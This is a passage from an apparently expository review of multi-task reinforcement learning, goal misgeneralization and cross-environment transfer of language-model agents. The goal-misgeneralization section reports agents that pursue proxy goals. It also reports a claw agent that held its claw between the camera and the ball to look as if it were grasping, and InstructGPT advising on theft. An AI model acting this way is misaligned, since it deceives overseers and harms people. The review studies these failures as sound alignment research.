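The two steps are equally long, but the plain sum gives the larger total improvement. So if the aim is good average performance, conflict alone is no reason to change the gradients. Yu and colleagues accept this, but argue that conflict does harm when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss has high curvature. High curvature makes the estimates in the table accurate only very close to the current weights, so a full-sized step can improve the button task by less than 3 and worsen the drawer task by more than 1.

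"Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning" tested PCGrad on Meta-World, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm performs tasks such as closing a door or placing an object. The agents used soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that trains a policy, the actor, together with a critic. A single SAC policy trained on all tasks could not master half of them in either the 10-task or the 50-task set. With PCGrad, the agent solved all 10 tasks in the first set and about 70% of the 50 in the second. Separate agents for each task eventually did equally well, but needed about 2 million more samples for the 10 tasks and 15 million more for the 50. Changing how the updates combined the gradients thus made joint training helpful instead of harmful.

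PCGrad changes both the direction and the length of an update, so Yu and colleagues also tested each change separately. Each change alone did worse than the full method, and changing only the length did much worse. This supports their view that direction matters, but it does not show how much of the original failure came from conflicting gradients.

A closer look at two tasks, reaching a point and pressing a button, provides weaker evidence. During the first 100 training iterations, curvature was high, and strong conflict was common until the PCGrad agent began to solve the button task, after which it became less frequent. The conflict may have slowed the agent's learning, but it may also have declined because the agent had learned the task.

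With more than two tasks, PCGrad compares each task's gradient with the others in random order. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) notes that this random order is important for good results, which suggests that removing the conflicting part may not always be right. Even with two tasks and simple convex losses, Yu and colleagues' guarantee allows training to stop short of the optimum if the gradients point in exactly opposite directions.

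### Rewards on different scales

One task can also dominate the updates because its rewards are larger. In the Atari game Crazy Climber, an agent's average return can exceed 2,500, while in Bowling it stays below 15. If the agent does 10% better than predicted in both games, its prediction errors are about 250 and 1.5. Standard updates are proportional to these errors, so the network changes far more in response to Crazy Climber.

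Researchers often clip rewards, meaning they limit the size of each one. This makes the games more alike but changes the agent's goal, since many small rewards can become worth more than a few large ones. Clipping also doesn't remove the difference between games with frequent rewards and games with rare ones.

In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) instead rescaled the returns of each game. PopArt keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ for each game and uses (return − μ)/σ in the updates. Both statistics change as the agent improves, which would alter the meaning of predictions the network has already learned. PopArt therefore adjusts the last layer to keep each prediction the same in game points. For example, with μ = 50 and σ = 10, a normalized prediction of 1 means 60 points. If μ rises to 100 and σ to 20, PopArt changes the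 output to −2, which still means 60 points.

Hessel and colleagues trained one policy on 57 Atari games, with and without clipped rewards. The baseline was IMPALA, an agent that learns from many copies of the games in parallel. The table shows the median human-normalized score across games, as a percentage.

| Agent | Clipped rewards | Original rewards |
|---|---|---|
| IMPALA | 59.7% | 0.3% |
| IMPALA with PopArt | 110.7% | 107.0% |

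With the original rewards, the baseline algorithm learned nothing in at least half the games. The games and the algorithm were the same in both columns, so the difference in reward scale caused this failure. PopArt also gives each game its own value output, which adds some capacity to the network. A control agent with these extra outputs but no normalization did slightly worse than ordinary IMPALA, so the added capacity doesn't explain the gain.

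PopArt helped less on 30 tasks in DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D environments with consistent physics and a first-person view. It raised the average score, with each task capped at 100%, from 60.6% to 73.5%.

### Too little network capacity

A network that is too small may be unable to represent good behavior for every task, even when the gradients and rewards cause no trouble. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling* by varying network size while keeping the tasks and algorithm the same. They trained SAC agents on the 10 Meta-World tasks for 2 million steps per task, with ten runs for each network size.

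McLean and colleagues began with an actor and a critic that each had three hidden layers of 1,024 units, then narrowed the layers of one or the other to 400 or 200 units. The cut to 200 removes about 96% of the weights between two hidden layers. Narrowing the actor made little difference, but narrowing the critic substantially reduced performance. They attribute this to the critic's harder job, because it has to estimate the value of actions in every task.

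The experiment shows that capacity can limit joint training, but without single-task agents for comparison, it does not show whether a large enough network removes all the harm. Increasing network size brought diminishing returns. Larger networks also showed signs of losing their ability to keep learning when trained on only a few tasks, and adding tasks reduced this problem. Extra tasks can therefore make a large network easier to train, even though they place more demands on it.

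### Remedies compared with plain joint training

Some reported gains from specialized methods shrink when plain joint training is tuned equally carefully. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) compared simply adding up the tasks' losses with PCGrad and several other methods that alter gradients, using the same experimental setup for all methods, on image classification and reinforcement learning. None of the specialized methods consistently beat the plain sum. The differences were either statistically insignificant or disappeared when the plain method used standard techniques to limit overfitting and stabilize training.

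On a task with two handwritten digits per image, the confidence intervals for gradient methods and for a plain sum of the task losses overlapped across ten runs. Kurin and colleagues suggest that gradient methods help partly because they reduce overfitting, which techniques that need less computation can also do. PCGrad needs a separate gradient for each task, so 50 tasks require 50 backward passes through the network, while summing the losses requires one.

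These results conflict with the large gains reported by Yu and colleagues, who had also tuned their baselines. One possible reason is that Kurin and colleagues normalized rewards for every method in their reinforcement-learning tests, which removes some of the difference in gradient size between tasks. Their findings therefore count against the need for PCGrad, but not against reward normalization. The evidence for normalization is stronger, since Hessel and colleagues tuned PopArt and its baselines with the same automatic search and found a very large difference.

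Gradient conflict may also be a poor predictor of harm. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *ForkMerge*, trained an image classifier on a target kind of picture, such as paintings, together with other kinds. Starting from the same partly trained network, they compared validation accuracy after one joint training step with accuracy after one step on the target pictures alone. Gradient conflict was not strongly correlated with negative transfer, which could be worse when the gradients agreed closely. An update that slows progress on the training pictures can still help on new ones if it reduces overfitting.

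The weight given to the other tasks mattered more. A small weight helped for paintings and a large one hurt, but every weight hurt for quick drawings, because the other pictures moved the training data further from the test data. ForkMerge trains two copies of the network, one on the target task and one on all the tasks, and regularly merges them in the proportion that gives the best validation accuracy. It can therefore discard the second copy's changes if joint training hurts. These experiments used fixed image datasets, so the results may not carry over to agents whose actions determine what data they see.

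Another approach is to share only part of the network. Soft modularization learns a different route through shared modules for each task. PaCo builds each task's weights as a different combination of shared sets of weights, and MOORE combines the outputs of several expert networks. The original studies often compared these designs with baselines that had fewer parameters. McLean and colleagues compared each design with a widened plain network that had no more parameters than the design, and the plain network matched or beat all three on Meta-World. They left out extra training losses that soft modularization and PaCo normally use, so the result applies to the network designs, not the complete methods.

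*Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) divides the prediction of what happens next among expert modules. It achieved a 74.5% success rate on the 50 Meta-World tasks from images alone, with 300,000 steps per task. Performance rose with the number of modules, but each module also adds parameters, so the increase could come from model size rather than specialization.

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Task-Specific Action Correction*, split each decision between two policies. A shared policy, trained on detailed rewards for each task, proposes an action â. A second policy, trained on a simple reward for reaching the goal, outputs a correction Δa, and the robot executes 2â + Δa, limited to the permitted range. With a range of −1 to 1, a proposal of 0.3 and a correction of −0.2 give 0.4. Feng and colleagues report better results than earlier methods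 on both Meta-World sets, and say that giving one policy both rewards did not work as well. The second policy also adds capacity, so the method should be compared with a plain network of the same size.

### Training several policies instead of one

A developer can avoid some interference by training a few policies and using each where it works best. Cho, Jayawardana and colleagues (2024), in *Model-Based Transfer Learning for Contextual Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method, MBTL, for families of environments that differ in one quantity, such as friction or road length. After a short start-up phase, it repeats these steps:

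1. From the policies trained so far, it estimates how well a new policy would do in each context if it trained there.
2. It assumes that the policy's performance falls in a straight line as the test context moves away from the training context.
3. It trains a policy in the context that promises the largest average improvement over the best existing policies.
4. It tests the new policy in all contexts without further training and records where it is now the best choice.

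For example, suppose a policy would score 0.9 at its training friction and lose 0.1 for each step away. Three steps away, it should score 0.6. If the best existing policy scores 0.4 there, the new one should raise the score by 0.2. MBTL also favors contexts where its estimates are uncertain.

Cho and colleagues compared this with one joint policy given the context as input, and with a separate policy for each context. The traffic tests covered signals, energy-saving driving and speed advice to drivers, with 40 or 50 contexts each. The control tests used simple simulated machines and robots, with 100 contexts each. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the table gives averages over 10 traffic tests and 12 control tests.

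| Training | Traffic | Control |
|---|---|---|
| One joint policy | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| One policy per context | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| 15 policies, contexts picked at random | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| 15 policies, contexts picked by MBTL | 0.77 | 0.90 |

The joint policy did worse than separate policies in 16 of the 22 tests and better in the other six. Among the traffic tests, it fell furthest behind in energy-saving driving with different shares of automated cars, where it scored 0.19 compared with 0.53 for separate policies.

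Separate training was also unreliable, which helps explain why 15 policies could outperform the 40 to 100 trained one per context. If training fails in one context, a policy from a neighboring context may still work there, but the one-policy-per-context method does not use it. Random selection did almost as well as MBTL, so most of the gain came from having several policies to choose from. Choosing among them requires recognizing the context and testing the policies in it beforehand. MBTL also handles variation in only one quantity, whereas a new warehouse may differ from the old ones in many ways.

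### A case in which other tasks improved the target task

Training an agent only on the situations it will face can work less well than also training it on others. Park, Kwon and Kim (2026), in *Scheduling of Variable-Speed Pumped Storage via Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a power plant that pumps water uphill when electricity is cheap and releases it through a turbine when electricity is expensive. One agent, the planner, sets the plant's hourly output a day ahead. A second, the controller, adjusts that output every five minutes as prices change. In use, the controller only has to carry out the planner's schedules, so these are its target.

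Park and colleagues trained one controller on 2,000 saved schedules from a planner, and a second on the same schedules plus seven types of synthetic ones, including random schedules and schedules for pumping in the cheapest hours and generating in the most expensive. The second controller earned $261 a day more than the first on the planner's schedules and an average of $260 a day more across all types of schedule. It did better on each of the seven types that left the controller any choice.

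This is a large effect for the controller. In a separate test of the whole plant, a learned controller earned only $167 a day more than one that followed the plan without trading, out of total earnings of about $7,600. Park and colleagues conclude that the synthetic schedules kept the controller from overfitting to the planner's schedules. This would fit the Procgen results for agents trained on few levels.

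The evidence comes from simulated prices and 30 test episodes per type of schedule. Park and colleagues report a p-value of 0.008, which is the probability of winning all seven comparisons if each were a fair coin toss. But the comparisons are not independent, because the same trained controllers produced all the results, so one unusually good training run could account for all seven wins. The mixed training also included the target schedules, so the experiment supports adding varied schedules to the target data, but not replacing the target data with them.

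## Experiments in which an agent stays capable but pursues the wrong goal

An agent can stay competent in a new environment but pursue the wrong goal, whereas overfitting, forgetting and interference between tasks all make it less competent. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on CoinRun, a Procgen game in which the coin always lies at the far right, and then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

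### Capability, goal and reward

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization for an agent trained to maximize a reward R, the intended objective. It occurs when the agent earns little of this reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward R′. Shah, Varma and colleagues add in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) that the agent must also be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new environment, meaning that a little further tuning would be enough for it to succeed. If the agent had no way of reaching the coin, it would be failing for lack of capability.

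One of their examples shows both kinds of failure. An agent in a simulated 3D world has to visit colored spheres in an order that changes with each episode, with a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. During training, a partner bot often visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the experimenters flipped the agent's view upside down, it lost capability and got stuck near the top of the map. When they instead paired it with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent pursued the wrong goal, skillfully following the bot past obstacles and collecting repeated penalties. It did far worse than a random policy, even though it could observe its past rewards.

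Greater capability can make such a failure worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) considers an agent that plans with a learned model of its environment and a learned estimate of reward. If the reward estimate is wrong, a more accurate model of the environment can help the agent reach the wrong goal more reliably.

A badly specified reward is a different fault, in which the agent scores well on a reward that favors unwanted behavior. Ngo and colleagues cite an agent that human supervisors rewarded for grasping a ball with a claw. It learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like grasping. In CoinRun the reward is correct, but the agent scores badly on it in the new levels. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a system can have both faults.

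It can be hard to tell whether a model learned the wrong goal from a sound reward or was trained on a faulty one without knowing what the training rewarded. InstructGPT, a language model finetuned on human preferences, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that it had learned to give informative answers to any question, harmful or not. But the human raters may have preferred such answers, in which case the reward was at fault.

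### Why training reward cannot separate the goals

Training changes a policy only in response to the rewards it earns. In CoinRun's training levels, going right earns the same reward as seeking the coin, so more training or more levels of the same kind cannot favor seeking the coin over going right. The network, the algorithm and chance then determine which goal the agent learns. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a substitute goal, or proxy, when it is easier to recognize than the intended goal or provides more frequent feedback.

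An agent can learn to pursue a proxy goal even when some training levels distinguish it from the true goal. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call a level distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than C short of the best return for the true goal. Suppose these levels make up a share α of training and β of deployment, and all other levels reward both goals alike. Returns run from 0 to 1, and training may stop at any policy within ε of the best average return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if α ≤ ε, training can produce a policy that is optimal for the proxy in deployment but falls more than βC short of the best average return for the true goal there.

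For example, suppose a policy scores 1 in ordinary levels and 0 in distinguishing ones. If 1% of training levels and 90% of deployment levels are distinguishing, the policy averages 0.99 in training and 0.10 in deployment. The theorem shows only that this can happen, since it doesn't model which of the acceptable policies an algorithm will find.

### Four games with a misleading coincidence

Langosco and colleagues trained agents with PPO in four modified Procgen games, using 100,000 levels and 200 million steps unless they stated otherwise. This was enough variety to learn each game by the standards of earlier Procgen experiments, but each training set contained a coincidental pattern that was absent from the test levels.

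| Game | Training levels | Test levels | Behavior in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin always at the right end | Coin anywhere within reach | Generally ran past the coin to the end |
| Maze, version 1 | Cheese always in the upper right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the upper right corner |
| Maze, version 2 | A yellow diagonal line is the goal | A yellow gem and a red diagonal line | Went to the gem 89% of the time |
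| Keys and Chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

The 89% comes from 102 trials and excludes cases in which the agent had to cross the red line to reach the gem. This result counts as misgeneralization only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow objects, and the training reward was equally consistent with both goals. In Keys and Chests, the agent earned rewards only for opening chests and needed one key for each, so half the keys in the test were useless. The agent sometimes spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of collected keys at the edge of the screen.

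In CoinRun, the share of coins collected is a poor measure of whether an agent is pursuing the coin, because an agent moving right often hits the coin by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation*, repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of levels, while a simple script that cycled among three rightward moves collected it in 55.50%. The agent's skill at avoiding monsters and pits could account for the difference.

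Shah and colleagues acknowledge that researchers designed many of the known examples to demonstrate goal misgeneralization. These examples show that it can occur, but provide little information about how often it does in practice. The agent that followed its partner is an exception, because its developers did not set out to produce the failure.

### Adding levels that separate the goals

Placing the coin randomly in 2% of CoinRun's training levels greatly reduced the problem, and doing so in more levels reduced it further. In the first maze, Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner. The agent kept using the corner as a proxy until the region was quite large, even though the proxy had become unreliable.

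Training can also lack variety because its episodes are too short. In Shah and colleagues' grid world, an agent collects apples and picks up shields against monsters that chase it. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around them. In 200-step episodes, they often destroyed all the monsters, causing a distribution shift themselves, and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes encountered situations without monsters during training and behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes.

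The 2% figure does not hold in other games. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three grid worlds modeled on those of Langosco and colleagues and varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%. With ordinary random sampling, agents in two of the worlds pursued the proxy until the share reached about 10%. In the third, a share of 1% was enough to prevent this.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore tested training that concentrates on levels with high regret. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret on levels where the cheese is away from the corner, so the curriculum should select those levels more often. In theory, a policy within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret also comes within ε of the best average return for any mixture of the permitted levels. In the corner maze, when 1% of levels were distinguishing, versions of the PLR and ACCEL curricula prevented the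 failure, but random sampling did not.

The practical methods must first find the distinguishing levels, and they too failed when these were rare enough. They also need good regret estimates. In Keys and Chests, ACCEL did worse than random sampling when it used the highest return so far as its estimate of the best possible return, because agents rarely earn a high return by chance in levels with few chests. With exact regret, ACCEL was robust in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested. Even then, the designers must be able to simulate those levels and give the right reward in them.

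### Learning several reward hypotheses

If the training data fit several goals, an alternative is to keep several hypotheses about the reward and decide among them later. Armstrong and colleagues tried this in CoinRun with an algorithm called ACE:

1. An agent trained on levels with the coin at the right end.
2. It explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, and the experimenters saved images from the first 50 steps of each. It received no rewards there.
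3. ACE compared these images with rewarded and unrewarded images from training and produced two candidate reward functions. One corresponded to reaching the right end and the other to getting the coin.
4. A "prudent" agent maximized the average of the two. For another agent, a person looked at one typical image for each candidate and chose the coin. That agent then trained for 100,000 steps on the new levels with the chosen reward function.

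The standard agent collected the coin in 59.13% of test levels, the prudent agent in 65.42%, and the agent with human feedback in 71.70%. Armstrong and colleagues describe the last result as a more than fourfold improvement, comparing that agent's margin over the always-right script (16.20 points) with the standard agent's (3.63 points). They also show the ACE agent turning back for a coin in a level where the standard agent kept jumping against the right wall.

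This is evidence that unlabeled images and a single human choice can help correct the goal. The ACE agent explored the new levels and trained in them, so this is not zero-shot transfer. The experiment covers one game in which two hypotheses were enough, and a richer environment could have many plausible proxies. Armstrong and colleagues give no score for an agent trained with the true reward on randomly placed coins, so it is unclear how much of the remaining 28% is due to the wrong goal. The algorithm is also proprietary, which makes the result hard to check.

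### Goals after training in sequence

An agent trained on one goal and then another might pursue the latest one. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested this with many small agents. Each agent saw an image of an 8 by 8 maze containing one goal object. It earned 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 points for every other step, and episodes lasted at most 200 steps. The object could be a black, red or blue cross, diamond, plus or ring, giving 12 combinations.

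Brown and Young trained 12 one-stage agents, each on a different object, for 3 million steps. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained them for another 3 million steps, one on each of the eight red and black objects, which gave 96 two-stage agents. To test the agents, they put two objects in the maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, if any. They added the color green and two new shapes for a total of 24 objects, and ran 100 episodes for each of the 276 pairs.

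The training reward had never required a choice between objects, so the agents could have chosen erratically. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and modeled the probability of choosing A over B as

σ(score of A − score of B),

where σ turns any number into a probability, as before. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and predicted which object the agent would reach more often in the rest. Leaving out near ties, they were right 89.73% of the time. Most of the agents' choices therefore followed a consistent ranking.

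Shape usually mattered more than color in these rankings. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, though one trained on a red diamond preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. The maze agent of Langosco and colleagues also favored color, choosing a yellow gem over a red line. Which feature prevails therefore seems to depend on the particular colors and shapes.

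Early goals also left lasting preferences. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. Nothing in the second stage penalized this preference, because its mazes contained only the red cross. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the preference for that feature, and the agent learned less of a preference for the new feature. For example, an agent trained first on a red object of another shape and then on a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. Reversing the order of two such goals could therefore change the final preferences considerably.

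### Predicting the goal from the training history

Brown and Young's prediction method, latent policy gradients, simulates how training changes ten numbers, in place of the network's 4.8 million weights. It works as follows:

1. A list φ describes each object by ten features, the four colors and six shapes, with 1 for each feature the object has and 0 for the others.
2. The value of an object is v = φ·Sw. Here w contains the ten latent numbers, and S is a matrix that controls how quickly each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects another.
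3. The predicted chances of reaching object a, object b or neither are proportional to e^(v of a), e^(v of b) and 1.
4. For each training stage, the method changes w in small steps that increase p + τh(p), where p is the probability of reaching that stage's goal. The entropy h(p) is largest at p = ½, so it keeps p below 1. The next stage starts from the resulting w.

With a single object in the maze, this process stops when the goal's value reaches 1/τ. The fitted τ is 0.698, which gives a value of 1.43 and an 81% chance of reaching the goal. Each stage changes w only enough to reach this target, which explains most of the patterns above. The table gives an invented example with a target of 1.4, in which all features start at 0, learn equally fast and don't affect one another.

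| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.05 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.05 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.70 |

In the third row, red is already worth 0.70 when the second stage begins. The red cross needs another 0.70 to reach the target, which red and cross share equally. The cross therefore ends with half the value it would have had without the first stage.

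The fitted S accounts for the differences between features. If training starts from zero and continues until it reaches the target, the cross contributes about 67% of a red cross's value, while the diamond contributes only about 44% of a red diamond's.

Brown and Young used 298 agents to fit S, τ and the starting value of w, which together contain 57 numbers. These included agents from 190 more training histories, in which the maze could also contain a distractor, a second object that gave no reward. The table shows the average prediction error, measured by KL divergence, which is 0 when predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies exactly.

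| Model | Held-out training histories | Two stages, fitted to one | Distractors, fitted without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Same, but ignores the order of stages | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| Same, but features don't affect one another | 0.179 | 0.207 | 0.176 |
| Same, but only the last stage counts | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

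Ignoring the earlier stage made predictions much worse, so that stage clearly matters. The order of the stages matters less, since modeling it improved predictions on held-out histories by less than the standard error. The improvement was larger when the researchers used one-stage agents to predict two-stage ones.

When fitted to all the data, the method had an error of 0.151. The lowest error possible for a model of this kind was 0.092, obtained by fitting a separate score for each agent and object directly to the agents' choices. The method achieved about 79% of the possible improvement over equal probabilities. It predicted the preferred object in 88% of clear-cut comparisons, or 79% excluding episodes in which the agent reached neither object.

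All of this evidence comes from one kind of maze, one learning algorithm and one network design. Each training history had at most two stages and was run only once. The model assumes that an object's value is the sum of its features' values, which suits colored shapes but may not suit more complex goals. The held-out tests used new training histories but the same 24 objects, so they do not show that the method can predict choices among objects with features absent from the fit. Applying the method elsewhere would require a suitable list of features and test data from many agents.

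### Whether the goal is only an interpretation

Goal-directedness is hard to define, and *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure it objectively. Any policy maximizes some reward, because one can always construct a reward function that favors exactly what the policy does. If every behavior counts as pursuing a goal, naming the goal adds no information beyond the behavior itself.

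Some formal measures are designed to exclude such empty explanations. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) can define goals over the states an agent brings about, not its actions. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) compares two ways of generating policies, such as picking one at random and picking a near-optimal policy for a random reward. A policy is more goal-directed if the second way is much more likely than the first to produce it.

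Langosco and colleagues used a similar comparison to separate the two kinds of failure in a small grid world. They compared how probable a path was for an agent heading to some square with how probable it was for a device with fixed reactions to what is in front of it. The method assigned a 99.99% probability that paths to the goal's old location came from an agent, but only 7% for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorized route. The researchers generated these paths by hand and chose the possible goals in advance, which leaves much of the interpretation to the experimenter. The calculation also becomes intractable in large environments.

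Experiments are better at identifying an agent's goal when the proposed goals predict different behavior. The CoinRun agent might have learned to move right or to reach the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent passed through it all 114 times it got there, which supports the idea that it had learned to move right. But its critic assigned the highest value to positions just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to the critic's estimates. The actor and the critic had learned different proxies, so describing the whole agent as having one goal is too simple.

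Brown and Young's test on held-out pairs also answers part of the objection. A goal invented to fit past choices would not be expected to predict new ones, but their scores predicted new choices with almost 90% accuracy. This supports treating the attributed preferences as real regularities in behavior, at least within these mazes. It does not show that the network represents a goal internally and plans toward it, but Shah and colleagues' definition does not require that. Ngo and colleagues consider it an open question how far policies without an explicit planning model represent goals internally and plan toward them.

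## Language-model agents tested outside the environments they were trained in

A language model learns from a large amount of text before it trains in any environment, so it can often do better than chance in one it has never tried. The baseline for transfer is therefore the model's score before training in the source environments, rather than the score from random guessing. Training in one environment can reduce the model's score in another to well below this baseline. An environment counts as unseen here if the agent's reinforcement learning did not use it, although the model may have read about similar tasks.

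### How a language model learns to act

The program that runs the environment gives the language model the task and the current observation as text. The model writes some reasoning and then an action, such as "open fridge". The program carries out the action and returns the next observation. The model is therefore the policy, and training changes its weights.

The two main studies of transfer between such environments both train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO that needs no critic. It works as follows:

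1. The agent attempts the same task eight times.
2. Each attempt i ends with a reward Rᵢ.
3. The algorithm compares each attempt with the others by computing its advantage, Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R).
4. It makes every token (a word or part of a word) more likely if it came from an attempt with a positive advantage, and less likely if the advantage was negative. As in PPO, it limits the size of each change. It also penalizes the policy for moving far from the original model.

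If two of the eight attempts succeed and earn a reward of 1, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The successful attempts have an advantage of +1.73 and the failed ones −0.58. If all eight attempts fail, their rewards are all the same, so the agent learns nothing from the task. A model that almost never succeeds therefore needs some other training first.

### The text environments

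| Environment | Task | Typical actions |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Buy a product that fits a written request on a simulated shopping site | search, click |
| SearchQA | Answer a question with the help of a search engine | search, answer |
| TextCraft | Make an item by the crafting rules of the game Minecraft | get, craft |
| ALFWorld | Do a household chore, such as heating an apple and putting it away | go to, take, open, heat |
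| BabyAI | Reach, pick up or open a named object in a grid world | turn left, move forward, pick up |
| SciWorld | Carry out a laboratory task, such as testing whether a substance conducts electricity | connect, pour, focus on |
| Sokoban | Push a box to a target without getting it stuck | up, down, left, right |

WebShop and ALFWorld are the most widely used of these environments. According to *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026), WebShop has over 1.1 million products and 12,000 shopping requests, and ALFWorld has 3,827 tasks of six kinds. ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens" after every invalid action, while BabyAI lists the valid actions at each turn.

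### Large gains in one environment, small gains in others

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of the language model Qwen2.5. They trained each model in one environment at a time and tested it in all five environments, with eight attempts per test task and at most 20 turns per attempt. The table gives average scores out of 100. The last column is the average change in the four environments the agent had not trained in.

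| Model and training | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI | Change in unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, before training | 15.30 | 23.66 | 14.50 | 13.19 | 61.83 | |
| 3B, WebShop | 87.86 | 25.84 | 18.50 | 23.06 | 70.91 | +6.29 |
| 3B, SearchQA | 22.97 | 41.78 | 22.75 | 12.13 | 65.72 | +4.69 |
| 3B, TextCraft | 14.46 | 22.16 | 73.88 | 11.00 | 63.73 | −0.66 |
| 3B, ALFWorld | 21.86 | 23.50 | 24.88 | 91.81 | 64.68 | +4.91 |
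| 3B, BabyAI | 28.36 | 22.63 | 16.75 | 4.50 | 86.55 | +1.40 |
| 7B, before training | 28.59 | 31.19 | 33.63 | 26.56 | 67.00 | |
| 7B, WebShop | 86.50 | 33.28 | 40.75 | 24.13 | 79.21 | +4.75 |
| 7B, SearchQA | 47.07 | 46.12 | 35.25 | 16.75 | 80.33 | +5.91 |
| 7B, TextCraft | 38.30 | 32.19 | 80.88 | 31.50 | 77.95 | +6.65 |
| 7B, ALFWorld | 34.31 | 29.59 | 36.13 | 92.00 | 72.91 | +3.13 |
| 7B, BabyAI | 10.25 | 29.41 | 39.25 | 28.13 | 88.79 | −3.23 |

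The 3B model gained an average of 51 points in the environment it was trained in, and the 7B model gained 41. In unseen environments, the average gains were 3.3 and 3.4 points, but results for individual pairs of training and test environments ranged from a gain of 18 points to a loss of 18. The abstract of the paper's later version, *Does Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, describes transfer to unseen environments as "unstable", while the first version used the word "weaker".

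Scores rose in 28 of the 40 combinations of model, source and unseen target. TextCraft and BabyAI scores rose after training in any other environment, while ALFWorld and SearchQA scores fell in 10 of 16 cases. Xi and colleagues suggest that TextCraft and BabyAI require little background knowledge, and that ALFWorld and SearchQA are harder targets because they check actions strictly and give little feedback. But they also classify TextCraft as checking actions strictly and rewarding only complete success. It matches ALFWorld on all five properties they list, so those properties cannot explain why TextCraft is an easier target.

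The largest gain came between two environments that both require search. Training on SearchQA raised the 7B model's WebShop score from 28.59 to 47.07. In an example from the paper, the original model pasted the whole shopping request into the search bar and got irrelevant products, while the trained model searched for the key details and picked the right item. Training on WebShop added only two points on SearchQA. An agent trained on ALFWorld did not learn to refine its searches, and in one SearchQA task it repeated nearly the same query until it failed.

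Transfer was much stronger within an environment than between environments. Xi and colleagues split each environment's tasks into easy and hard by how well the 7B model did on them before training. Training the model only on easy WebShop tasks raised its score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5. In seven of ten cases, training on easy tasks first and then hard ones gave a better overall score than mixing them. So the agents learned skills that worked on new and harder tasks, but most of those skills worked only with the same site, actions and rules.

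### The fall after BabyAI training

After training on BabyAI, the 7B model's score on WebShop fell from 28.59 to 10.25, the worst result in the table. Xi and colleagues attribute the drop to BabyAI's list of valid actions. They think the agent came to depend on the list, lost some of its ability to plan, and then failed to produce valid actions in environments without one.

The 3B model's results count against this explanation. That model trained with the same list, yet its WebShop score rose from 15.30 to 28.36. Its ALFWorld score fell from 13.19 to 4.50, while the 7B model's rose slightly. If dependence on the list were the only cause, the two models' scores should have fallen on the same benchmarks.

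Liu and Sjoqvist tested the explanation in a 2026 Stanford course report, *How Does Scaffolding Affect Cross-Environment Generalization in LLM RL Fine-Tuning?* They trained one 3B model on BabyAI with the list of valid actions and another with only a few fixed examples of valid actions. Both improved on BabyAI from 27.3% to about 32%. Without the list at test time, they scored 27.3% and 28.1%, compared with 18.8% for the original model, so training with the list had not made the agent noticeably more dependent on it. On ALFWorld, both models scored 1.3%, the same as before training, and adding a list of valid actions there did not help.

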